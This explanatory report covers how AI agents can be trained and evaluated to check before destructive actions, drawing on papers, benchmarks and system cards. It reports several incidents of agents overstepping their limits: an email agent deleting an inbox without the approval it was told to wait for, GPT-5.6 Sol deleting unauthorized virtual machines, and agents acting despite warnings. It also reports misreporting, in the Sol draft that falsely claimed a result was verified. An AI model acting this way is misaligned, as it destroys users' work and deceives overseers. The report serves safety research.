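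The learner may also need to ask the mentor very often. When situations differ in n ways, the upper bound on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 3% of them if situations differ in one way and about 53% if they differ in ten. The learner must also measure similarity perfectly, observe everything relevant about its situation and know what kinds of pattern the mentor might follow. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

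Language models are trained on a lot of text about databases and payments, and they can often look up what a command does. So the negative result is more relevant to facts that no public text contains, such as what a company keeps on a particular disk. To learn those facts, an agent needs a safe way to check or a person who knows them.

### The inbox that was too large

In February 2026, an agent that had behaved well for weeks on a small task went wrong on a larger version of it. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to sort email. According to her public account, reported in Fortune (2026), she told the agent to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly delete her inbox.

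According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent had followed this procedure on a low-stakes test inbox for weeks, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

These reports all rely on Yue's posts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails. It is well established that Yue described the incident this way, but the number of lost emails and the cause are less certain.

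Yue believes the larger inbox triggered context compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task approaches that limit, the surrounding software replaces older text with a summary. She thinks the summary left out her instruction to wait, which is plausible because a summary can easily drop a single sentence. But Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. She didn't know whether she had missed one.

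If Yue is right about the cause, the test inbox differed from the real one in a way that more weeks of successful trials would not have revealed. If an agent can read 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once and each email takes up 400, the software will have to summarize the conversation after about 500 emails. An agent that handles 100 emails a day, starting a new session each day, never reaches that point, even after months. As with CrowdStrike's earlier releases, none of those trials could have exposed the fault.

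Yue could have run the agent on a copy of the full inbox with a delete tool that only recorded its requests. If the agent had tried to delete anything without permission, the log would have shown it. The same rehearsal could have tested whether she could stop the agent from her phone.

A rehearsal might still miss the fault, because a model may write a different summary each time. It would be safer for the email software to block every deletion until Yue approved it on a separate screen. That rule wouldn't depend on the agent's memory, so it would still apply after the software summarized the conversation.

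### Making the trial resemble the full action

A developer can look for this kind of mismatch before a trial by listing how the trial differs from the full action. The differences below have caused trouble in earlier examples or could easily do so.

| Feature | A misleading trial | A better trial |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The agent sends a test newsletter only to the company's own mail server | Send it to company-owned inboxes at the email providers that customers use |
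| Permissions | A cleanup works with an administrator's access, but the nightly job has less and stops halfway | Run the trial with the account that will do the full job |
| Type of data | All the test invoices are in dollars, but some of the real ones are in yen, which has no cents | Include every currency in the full set |
| Load | Twenty requests succeed, but the server blocks anyone who sends more than 100 a minute | Send harmless read requests at the planned speed, with the server owner's permission |
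| Length of context | The agent remembers a rule for 50 emails but has to handle 5,000 | Run the whole task on a copy |

Any trial differs from the full action in some way, but two probes can cover different features. An agent with 20,000 emails to delete could rehearse the whole deletion on a copy of the mailbox, which tests the full size without the real effects. It could also delete a small batch from the live mailbox to test the real effects. Together, these probes would still miss a problem that appears only when the live mail server has to delete thousands of emails at once.

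The agent can limit the damage from such a problem by increasing the batch size gradually. Suppose the server fails on any batch of more than 500 emails. If the agent goes from a trial of 20 straight to the remaining 19,980, it exposes all of them to the failure. If it doubles the batch each time, it first exceeds the limit with a batch of 640. Doubling is less useful when even one failure is unacceptable, whatever its size, and it doesn't protect against a supplier who behaves well only while the sums are small.

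Sometimes it is easier to change the full action to match the trial. If the agent has worked reliably on 100 emails at a time, the company can divide the 20,000 emails into 200 sessions, each with a fresh context and the full instructions, so that no session is longer than those in the trial. The agent still has to watch for effects that accumulate across sessions, such as deletions that count toward a daily limit. It also shouldn't split a payment to stay below a bank's limit for fraud reviews, because that would remove a check on the payment.

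## Training agents to probe only when it pays

Nobody can list in advance every way a trial might mislead an agent, so the agent has to recognize many risky moments on its own. Its training largely determines whether it does. Developers train most agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores many attempts at each task.

A destructive mistake usually does little lasting harm in training. A coding agent may practise on a copy of a computer, which the training software discards after each attempt. If the agent wipes the disk, it fails one task, just as it would after a small arithmetic error, and starts the next task with a new disk. On a customer's computer, wiping the disk would do far more harm than the arithmetic error.

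### A reward with three terms

A developer can put that difference back into the reward:

R = V × (task done correctly) − c × (number of probes) − L × (irreversible harm done)

V is the task's value, and c and L are the probe cost and the loss from the break-even rule. The task and harm brackets are each 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task, loses 0.5 for each probe and loses 500 for causing irreversible harm. Its planned action is wrong 2% of the time, and taking a wrong action causes the harm. A probe catches 90% of wrong actions, which the agent can then correct to finish the task. The table shows the average reward for each choice when the developer includes only some of these terms in the reward.

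| Terms in the reward | Act without probing | Probe first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task value | 9.80 | 9.98 | 0 |
| Task value and probe cost | 9.80 | 9.48 | 0 |
| Harm | −10.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Task value and harm | −0.20 | 8.98 | 0 |
| All three | −0.20 | 8.48 | 0 |

When only task success counts, a probe adds just 0.18 points, because it prevents failure in fewer than one task in fifty. Even a small penalty for the extra turn outweighs that gain, so the agent learns to skip the probe. In an environment that can be reset without penalty, skipping it is the better choice.

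If the reward only penalizes harm, the agent does best by refusing everything, an extreme form of POLAR's loss of useful work. If it can't refuse, it will probe before every action, however trivial. Adding the task's value to the reward makes probing better than refusing, but without a penalty for each probe, the agent has no reason to avoid previewing the same deletion five times.

With all three terms, the agent should probe here but take safer actions without probing. If a mistake loses only 5 points because the agent can restore the file, acting directly earns 9.70 on average and probing earns 9.47. But the agent can learn this distinction only if its training includes both kinds of action and it has some way to tell them apart. If every training task involves a dangerous deletion, an agent that always probes will score as well as one that can judge when to probe.

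Developers should not reward agents for running probes, because an agent could then earn points by running previews and ignoring the results. They should also take the results of checks from the tool's log rather than the agent's account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that an equation had been "computed and verified", although it knew this was false.

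### When disasters are rare

Even a well-designed reward can teach the wrong habit if the harm is rare. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the usual formula in *Look Before You Leap: Autonomous Exploration for LLM Agents*, which is unrelated to Althoubi's paper with the same main title. Each attempt gets an advantage, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely:

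advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In the example above, a group of eight attempts might include four with a probe and four without. In 92% of such groups, none of the four unprobed actions goes wrong. The unprobed attempts then earn 10 points each and the probed ones earn 9.5. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this half-point difference into advantages of +1 and −1, which strongly push the agent towards skipping the probe.

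When one unprobed action goes wrong, it earns −500 and gets an advantage of about −2.6. The other seven attempts get about +0.4 each, including the three that skipped the probe and were lucky. Averaged over many groups, training pushes the agent to skip the probe, although probing earns almost 9 points more per task. In groups like these, training starts to favor probing only when about a quarter of the unprobed actions go wrong, and making L larger hardly changes that threshold.

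This follows from the formula under simple assumptions, but none of the studies described here tested it. A developer could avoid the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation, or by planting far more errors in the training tasks. But if a third of the training tasks contain a wrong target, the agent may probe too much in real use, as if errors were just as common there. One solution is to estimate the chance of a mistake separately and give the agent that estimate.

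### Giving the agent the odds

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested this approach in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, starting with a game in which one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. On each turn, the agent can check a box or commit to one, which ends the game. Each check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount γ between 0 and 1, so checking reduces the prize more when γ is low.

The paper's main text says that the agent should commit when the most likely box has a probability above γ. This is exactly right for two boxes, because a single check then reveals where the prize is and leaves it worth γ. With more boxes, the agent may still be unsure after a failed check. If q is the probability of the most likely box and V′ is the value of continuing with the others, the agent should commit when

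q ≥ γ × (q + (1 − q)V′)

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the three boxes have probabilities of 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%. Committing immediately earns 0.45 on average. Checking the first box earns only about 0.36, because the check halves the reward and more than half the time leaves the agent with two equally likely boxes. An agent following the simple rule would check anyway, since 45% is below 50%. Ding and colleagues scored the agents against the exact calculation, which is in their appendix.

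They ran 100 games with three boxes, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can write out its reasoning before acting.

| What the model had | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither probabilities nor reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |

Perfect play would have earned 0.649. The rise from 23% to 94% is partly a result of the test's design, because a model that doesn't know the probabilities can't know which box to prefer. But even with the probabilities, the model tended to check every box whatever the odds when it didn't reason first. Even a small model can therefore make this calculation well if it has the probabilities and room to reason.

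Real tasks don't come with probabilities, so for factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected its stated confidence using past results. This reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. The model then had to decide whether to answer from memory or accept a penalty to look up a document. Its reward was 0.293 with the corrected estimates and 0.283 without them.

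The third task is the closest to an agent's work. The model had to write code to read a data file without knowing which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used or whether to skip a header row. The filename gave hints, such as "eu", which made a semicolon separator more likely. The model could run a small test that revealed one of these settings, or run its code and see whether it worked. Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for running the code from half to four times the penalty for a test.

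Ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach the model to adapt to the penalty, and at all four penalty levels it ran a test before its first attempt at the code every time. The untrained model had the same habit, and training did not correct it. In the new method, a separate small program learned to predict the file's format from its name, and the agent trained with those predictions in its instructions. The agent then sometimes ran the code before testing, but less often when the penalty for running code was high.

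The average reward rose 3.5%, from 0.259 with ordinary training to 0.268 with the predictions. The gain was statistically significant at the two lowest penalties for running code, but there was no gain at the two highest, where testing first is usually sensible anyway. At the three lower penalties, the trained agent was not significantly better than a fixed rule that used the predictions and always ran the code first. At the highest penalty, it was no better than a fixed rule that always tested first. A developer who knew the penalty could have chosen the right rule without training the agent, although the code-first rule still needs the small program that predicts formats.

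Bad estimates can be worse than none. When Ding and colleagues gave the agent confidently wrong estimates, its reward fell to 0.203. Estimates that treated every format as equally likely led to a reward of 0.251, slightly below the result of ordinary training. Developers should therefore check the estimates before relying on them.

The experiments support giving agents explicit odds and costs. A payment agent, for example, could be told that about 5% of payments to newly changed accounts have been wrong, and how much a test payment costs. But none of the tasks involves irreversible harm. A wrong answer earns nothing, and code that misreads a file does no damage, so the experiments don't show that an agent would use the odds and costs well when a rare mistake could destroy a database.

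### Learning when to stop checking

An agent that probes also has to decide when it knows enough. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) taught agents to make this decision using pairs of almost identical examples. They used 1,233 medical problems in which a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient. After each answer, they measured how often a separate model could diagnose the patient correctly from the conversation so far.

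They looked for answers that raised this success rate by at least 50% and labelled those points "terminate", meaning the doctor should stop asking. They then replaced only the last question and answer with a less useful pair, so that the success rate fell below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue". GPT-4o wrote a reason for each label. They then trained a model with three billion parameters to imitate the reasons and decisions.

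The pairs keep the model from using conversation length to decide when to stop. A model trained on ordinary examples learned to stop as conversations grew longer, whatever the patient had said. Both conversations in a pair are the same length, so the model has to rely on what the last answer revealed. The model trained with CaRT stopped at the right moment more often than the one trained on ordinary examples. On 200 skin-disease cases unlike its training data, it still did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions, though by a smaller margin. The untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples did worse than stopping after a fixed number.

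There is less evidence that the written reasons help. In a test on 102 conversations, the model trained on pairs alone made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the model that also learned the reasons. Liu, Qu and colleagues argue that reasons help a model generalize, on the grounds that a simple classifier could make better use of the internal representations of the model that learned them. But that comparison used only about 30 test conversations. The reasons did make the model's decisions steadier over the course of a conversation.

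The researchers also tried reinforcement learning after the training on pairs, and it led to longer conversations in the medical experiment. The reward there was plus one point for each correct decision and minus one for each wrong one, with no penalty for asking questions. That may be why the conversations grew, although the paper doesn't establish the cause. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, reinforcement learning made the model think slightly longer without getting more problems right.

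Developers could build similar pairs for probes. In both transcripts, an agent looks up a volume it plans to delete, and the only difference is that the reply includes "environment: staging" in one and "environment: production" in the other. The agent should delete the volume in the first case and stop in the second. Training on such pairs might teach it to use the result of a lookup instead of just performing one, but CaRT tested only diagnosis and mathematics.

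### Exploring before the task

CaRT assumes the agent already asks reasonable questions. Ye, Shi and colleagues studied whether agents explore at all when they have no task. They gave models up to 100 steps in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. Before each test, they listed the places, objects and possible actions a good explorer should find. An agent's coverage is the share of these it found.

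Training for task success made agents explore less. Average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for the small model Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the laboratory, Qwen2.5-7B explored for about 63 steps before training but only about seven afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from late 2025, reached 89.5% coverage, so language models don't inevitably explore poorly.

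The researchers then trained the model on a mix of exploration and ordinary tasks, with five task attempts for every exploration attempt. Each exploration attempt earned a reward equal to its coverage. The table shows average success across the three worlds, with and without a period of exploration before the task.

| Model and training | Task only | Explore, then do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 68.4% | 67.4% |
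| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed training | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed training | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Mixed training helped even when the agent went straight to the task, perhaps partly because the agent learned to respond to errors. In failed attempts, the agent repeated actions 63% of the time and never recovered from an error when it was trained only on tasks. With mixed training, the repetition rate was 25% and the recovery rate was 20%.

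Exploration helped only when the agent did it well. When a small model did the same tasks with notes from different explorers, Claude's notes raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, while the small model's own notes lowered it by 2.2. In the household world, notes from only ten steps of exploration made results worse no matter which trained agent wrote them. A few careless probes could also fill an agent's context with details that distract it from the task.

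This study shows that developers can directly train agents to gather information, but it doesn't show how to make them selective. The reward increases with everything the agent discovers, whether or not it matters, and includes no penalty for the steps taken. In a live system, that would encourage an agent to try every tool it could find, including the ones that delete things. Developers should use a reward like this only on copies of live systems and add a penalty for each step. The agent could then explore the documentation and read-only tools before starting real work.

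### What laboratories report

OpenAI has published the longest series of results on training against destructive actions. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files while the models were working. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning tasks, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

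OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for the next model. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI then added instructions for Codex to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes further training in which a model has to undo its own work after a long task without touching the user's. The table shows how well each model avoided destroying a user's changes, where 1 is a perfect score.

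| Model | Avoidance score | Date of the system card with the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, then 0.88 | April and July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 |
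| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | July 2026 |

The improvement up to GPT-5.5 is large, but training may not explain all of it. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful. It trained GPT-5.6 to work without them and more independently, and the score fell. The models also became more capable in other ways over the same period.

The score doesn't measure probing either, because an agent can avoid overwriting a file by never editing it as well as by checking it first. In July, OpenAI therefore reported a second score for completing a difficult task without overwriting anything. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. Sol scored 0.83 for avoidance alone, so it must have left the user's data intact but failed the task in about 39% of cases.

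The same card describes a case in which the model ignored the warning from a failed lookup. A user had authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When it couldn't find those names where it looked, it turned to machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped programs running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. An agent trained only to run lookups could make the same mistake, so developers also have to train it to stop when a lookup fails.

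OpenAI suspects that such behaviour comes partly from the model's greater persistence. It found that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely, and that instructions emphasizing persistence could make them more common. A reward for finishing tasks could produce this kind of persistence, since an agent that stops because a machine name is missing doesn't finish its task.

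Some users soon reported serious losses. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects several of these reports, including one from founder Matt Shumer, who said Sol had deleted nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup. According to Vaughan, all the reported deletions happened in full-access mode, without a sandbox to limit what the agent could reach. nocode.tech quotes Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex, giving the same explanation.

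According to a brief summary on the website 0dev, OpenAI responded with new instructions, stricter automatic checks on deletion commands and more reinforcement learning. A company with an urgent problem is right to try several measures at once, but outsiders then can't tell which one worked.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browser and office environments. Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview attributes these improvements to changes throughout training, from how data was chosen to how attempts were graded. It gives no avoidance score, so Astra can't be added to the table.

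Anthropic relies more on explanation. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, mostly explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways, with firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions and says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. That advice is about approval, but the same moment is usually the best time for a probe.

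### Whether the habit carries over

An agent that learns to protect files in training may not protect databases, payments or virtual machines, and OpenAI's results give reason for concern. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions during a task, but only 0.08 for preserving the user's work when it had to undo its own changes at the end of a long task. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI trained for that situation, scored 0.57. The second test is harder, so scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable, but a general habit of checking whose work a file contains should have helped with both.

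Research on other kinds of behaviour has had similar results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model on a quite different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

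For probing, this suggests training agents on why a check matters as well as on examples of checks. In training, an agent might advise an engineer who is about to run a migration, or explain why one preview was worth running and another was not. This is an inference, since Kutasov and colleagues did not study probes. Ethical misconduct and careless deletion may also have different causes. A model can explain why backups matter and still fail to detect that the address in its command belongs to the live database.

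Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training does carry over well, but developers shouldn't assume that theirs will. To find out, they could train an agent on files and databases, then test it on payments, with different tool names and no mention of safety.

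Some evidence from exploration is also encouraging. When Ye, Shi and colleagues moved objects, changed the conditions for actions and added distractions in the household world, the agent with mixed training lost less of its performance than the one trained only on tasks. But these changes were all within one familiar game, and adapting to them is much easier than moving from deleting files to sending money.

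### Training, instructions and enforced rules

Instructions are the quickest to change. A company can immediately add "preview every deletion" and list which of its systems are live. Instructions can also help an agent reason, as the supplied probabilities did in the box game. But an agent can lose an instruction when software summarizes a long conversation, as Summer Yue believes happened to hers. It can also ignore an instruction, as the PocketOS agent did, or follow a competing one to keep going until the job is done.

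Training doesn't depend on an instruction staying in the context, and it can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for. But its effects are harder to inspect or correct than a written rule, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will check. If an agent learns to check 98% of the deletions that need it, it will still skip about 20 checks in every 1,000 such deletions. Those skips probably won't be random, because the agent is most likely to skip a check when it is confidently wrong about the target.

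An enforced rule works no matter how confident the agent is. By default, OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox with no network access, where it can edit files only in the current project. OpenAI's system card for the first Codex model listed accidental data destruction as a possible mistake without a sandbox. If Vaughan is right that every reported deletion happened outside the sandbox, then the sandbox prevented accidental deletions, which the model's training failed to do. But users turned it off, presumably because it stopped the agent from doing things they wanted.

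Rules also fail where nobody anticipated the danger. A rule that requires a preview before every database change would not have helped the developer whose preview emptied the database. A sandbox would not have protected the work on machines 5, 6 and 7 either, because the user wanted the agent to delete machines and had to give it access. A more specific rule, requiring the software to check each machine's name against the list the user approved, would have worked there.

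Enforcement can make an agent run a probe but can't make it interpret the result correctly. Software can compare a row count with a limit or a name with a list, but it is harder for software to detect that 380 inactive accounts belong to paying customers. It is therefore best to enforce the checks that software can evaluate where the potential losses are largest, and to train agents to make the remaining judgements. Instructions can supply local facts, such as which databases are live.

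### A proposed recipe

These findings suggest the following way to train agents to probe selectively, though none of the studies above tested all of its parts together.

1. Build practice tasks on copies of real systems, with some wrong targets, outdated backups and misleading names. Include many harmless actions that need no check. At the end of each attempt, compare all the data with what should be there, so that the software notices damage outside the task.
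2. Use the reward with three terms. Set L according to how hard the damage would be to undo, charge each probe for the time and money it takes, and don't let the training method shrink a rare disaster to the size of an ordinary mistake.
3. Give the agent an estimate of how likely each type of action is to be wrong, based on past records. Vary the estimates and the costs between tasks, and make the errors occur at the stated rates, so that the agent has to read the numbers instead of learning one habit.
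4. Add pairs of transcripts in which one line of a probe's result changes the right decision. Include failed lookups after which the agent should stop, and explain each decision in writing.
5. Keep the enforced checks in place during training and afterwards. Record each time the agent would have broken one, because the software will otherwise hide how often the agent still gets it wrong.

The third step is the hardest to get right. If a company estimates that 1% of deletions have the wrong target when the true figure is 5%, the agent may learn to use the estimate perfectly and still skip checks that would have been worth making. L is also hard to estimate. A company can price a lost day of bookings, but it may have no good figure for the loss of its customers' trust.

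A developer with little money should probably start with the enforced checks and the supplied estimates, since neither requires changing the model. In Ding and colleagues' file-reading task, adding the predictions to the instructions raised the untrained model's reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Reinforcement learning without the predictions had a larger effect, raising it to 0.259, but it needed 1,400 practice files and a reliable way to score every attempt.

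## Measuring whether an agent probes well

A developer who has trained an agent to probe, or written rules that make it probe, still needs to find out whether it does so at the right moments. The usual score, the share of tasks completed correctly, doesn't measure this well. Most actions are right, so an agent that never checks anything usually succeeds. An agent that checks everything also succeeds, but it can use several times the resources it needs.

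### Equal success at very different costs

Suppose an agent faces 200 tasks. A wrong action loses 1,000 units in half of them and 5 units in the other half. In each half, one task in ten has a fault. A probe loses 2 units and always reveals the fault if there is one, and the agent can then correct it with no further loss.

| Policy | Probes | Tasks done correctly | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never probe | 0 | 180 | 10 × 1,000 + 10 × 5 = 10,050 |
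| Always probe | 200 | 200 | 200 × 2 = 400 |
| Probe only high-stakes tasks | 100 | 190 | 100 × 2 + 10 × 5 = 250 |
| Probe only low-stakes tasks | 100 | 190 | 100 × 2 + 10 × 1,000 = 10,200 |

With these figures, a probe is worthwhile when more than 20 is at stake. Always probing has the highest success rate, but it costs 60% more than probing only the high-stakes tasks. With 1,000 low-stakes tasks instead of 100, always probing would cost 2,200 instead of 700.

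Counting probes also doesn't show whether an agent probes well. The last two policies make the same number of probes and complete the same number of tasks, but one costs about 40 times as much as the other.

### What to measure

A hypothetical agent probes 80 of the high-stakes tasks and 40 of the low-stakes ones. It finds eight high-stakes faults and four low-stakes ones. It corrects all of them except two high-stakes faults, where it reads the warning and goes ahead anyway. This agent also completes 190 tasks correctly.

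| Measure | Definition | This agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe rate | Share of tasks the agent probes, at each level of stakes and uncertainty | 80% at high stakes, 40% at low stakes |
| Over-probing | Share of probes that cost more than the expected loss they avoid | 40 of 120 |
| Missed probes | Share of tasks worth probing that the agent doesn't probe | 20 of 100 |
| Power to reveal the fault | Share of faults that the chosen probe could have shown | 100%, by assumption |
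| Response to failed probes | Share of failed probes after which the agent changes its decision | 10 of 12 |
| Irreversible loss | Losses that nobody can restore or make good | 4,000 |
| Total cost | Probes plus all losses, compared with the best possible policy | 4,270, against 250 |

Half of the irreversible loss comes from probes the agent skipped and half from warnings it ignored, so more probing would fix only the first problem.

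An evaluator should judge each probe by what the agent could have known beforehand. All 80 of this agent's high-stakes probes were worth making, even though 72 found nothing. Needless repetition is easier to identify because software can find it in the log. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that study electricity grids, records every duplicate validation.

An agent should be compared with the best possible policy that faces the same limits. An all-knowing policy would correct all 20 faults without probing, which makes it an unfair standard. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) defines a more suitable standard for choosing between candidate answers, in which the best policy has a limited budget and can use only the results it has obtained within that budget.

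Total cost also depends heavily on luck. Suppose an agent follows the best policy but skips ten of the 100 high-stakes probes at random. Its expected cost is 1,230, but about a third of the time none of the ten skipped tasks has a fault, and its total is 230, less than the best policy's 250. Evaluators should therefore report missed probes as well as losses.

### Looking before a risky move

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests five language models in a grid game. The agent sees only nearby squares and has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It can use energy to scan a wider area or reveal hidden squares. Certain squares turn into a key, a hazard or nothing when the agent touches them. They become keys only if the agent has plenty of energy, so looking around too much can leave it without enough energy to get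 one.

Each model played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. GPT-5 mini spent many more of its early turns looking than the other leading models. On the largest grid, it won 30% of its games in an average of 42 steps, while GPT-5.2 won 26% in an average of 85. On the smallest, GPT-5 mini won 34%, compared with 48% for GPT-5.2. Qwen3 touched unknown squares early, hardly looked around, and won one of its 150 games.

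These results suggest that looking early can save effort later, but they are weak evidence that it improves success. With 50 games, each success rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The step counts cover only games the agent won, so an agent that wins only easy games will seem efficient. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report how often agents looked at each stage of the game, but not whether a particular scan changed the next risky move. They prompted the agents to "act robustly under uncertainty" and warned them that observations might be wrong, so the agents may have looked more than they otherwise would.

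*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied lookups immediately before an irreversible action. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search returns one reservation but reports two matches, and the agent can see the other with one more call. The researchers used 16 tasks like this and ran each agent 80 times in each condition.

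| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One of two matches, and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages show how often the agents took the action. When the search reported a second match, the three newest models opened it every time and never acted without asking. Most earlier models opened it in fewer than half of their runs. Agents took the action in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't open the second match, but rarely in runs where they did.

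This is good evidence that the newest models can probe when a tool gives them a clear reason to. It doesn't show that they probe only when it's worthwhile, because an extra lookup was always worthwhile when the search reported two matches. It also doesn't show that they check for problems without such a prompt, since they acted almost as often when the search gave no sign of a second match as when there was only one match.

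Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can read differs between two situations, it will act before asking a question equally often in both. An evaluator shouldn't count a missed probe against an agent if no available probe could have revealed the fault.

The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and zip code to tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The original tasks never contained such a pair, so they couldn't expose this mistake. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A tool that required a matching street address prevented every such change, so these scores depend on the tool at least as much as on the agent. With that tool, the earlier agents completed as many tasks as they had without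 the second customer.

Prompts can change the results just as much. When the search reported two matches, adding one line that limited the agent to what the user's words authorized reduced how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. But with that line, 16 of the 36 agents also refused most requests that had only one match. Only seven became selective, still acting on most single matches but much less often when there were two. A test that included only faulty requests would not have shown this difference.

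*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a conflicting record, that should make the agent stop or ask. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models acted correctly 81% of the time but stopped correctly only 59% of the time. They were no better at stopping when the task would change data than when it only required a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

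The study also tested whether agents use what they find. Some reasons to stop appear only after the agent has called a tool. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent had already seen the reason in a tool's output and continued anyway, so more lookups wouldn't have prevented those failures.

### Checking work that is already done

Agents that write code check their work constantly, but usually after making changes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. For each attempt, the researchers used language models to identify when the agent first had a complete solution, then recreated the computer's state at that moment and ran the official grader on it. They compared the grader's result with that of the agent's first round of checks.

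| Question | Average result |
|---|---|
| How often did agents check a complete solution? | 99.5% |
| How often did the check expose a wrong solution? | 61.4% |
| How often did a right solution pass? | 90.3% |
| How often was a solution that passed actually right? | 51.5% |
| How often did the agent repair an error it had found? | 49.4% |

In the break-even rule's terms, these checks had a false-pass rate m of almost 39% and a false-alarm rate f of at most 10%. A pass was weak evidence because only about a third of the first solutions were right. Passes from the same checks would have been much more reliable if most solutions had been right.

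Comparing agents by the share of their own errors they catch can be misleading. GPT-5.5 caught 50% of its wrong solutions, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%. But GPT-5.5's first solution was right 49% of the time, compared with 12% for Qwen3.5-9B, so GPT-5.5's remaining errors were probably harder to find. A fair comparison would give every agent the same planted faults.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways to organize checking in an agent's harness, the software around the agent. It tested seven models on about 30 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks. The table shows the range of average gains, in percentage points, for each type of design.

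| Type of check | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
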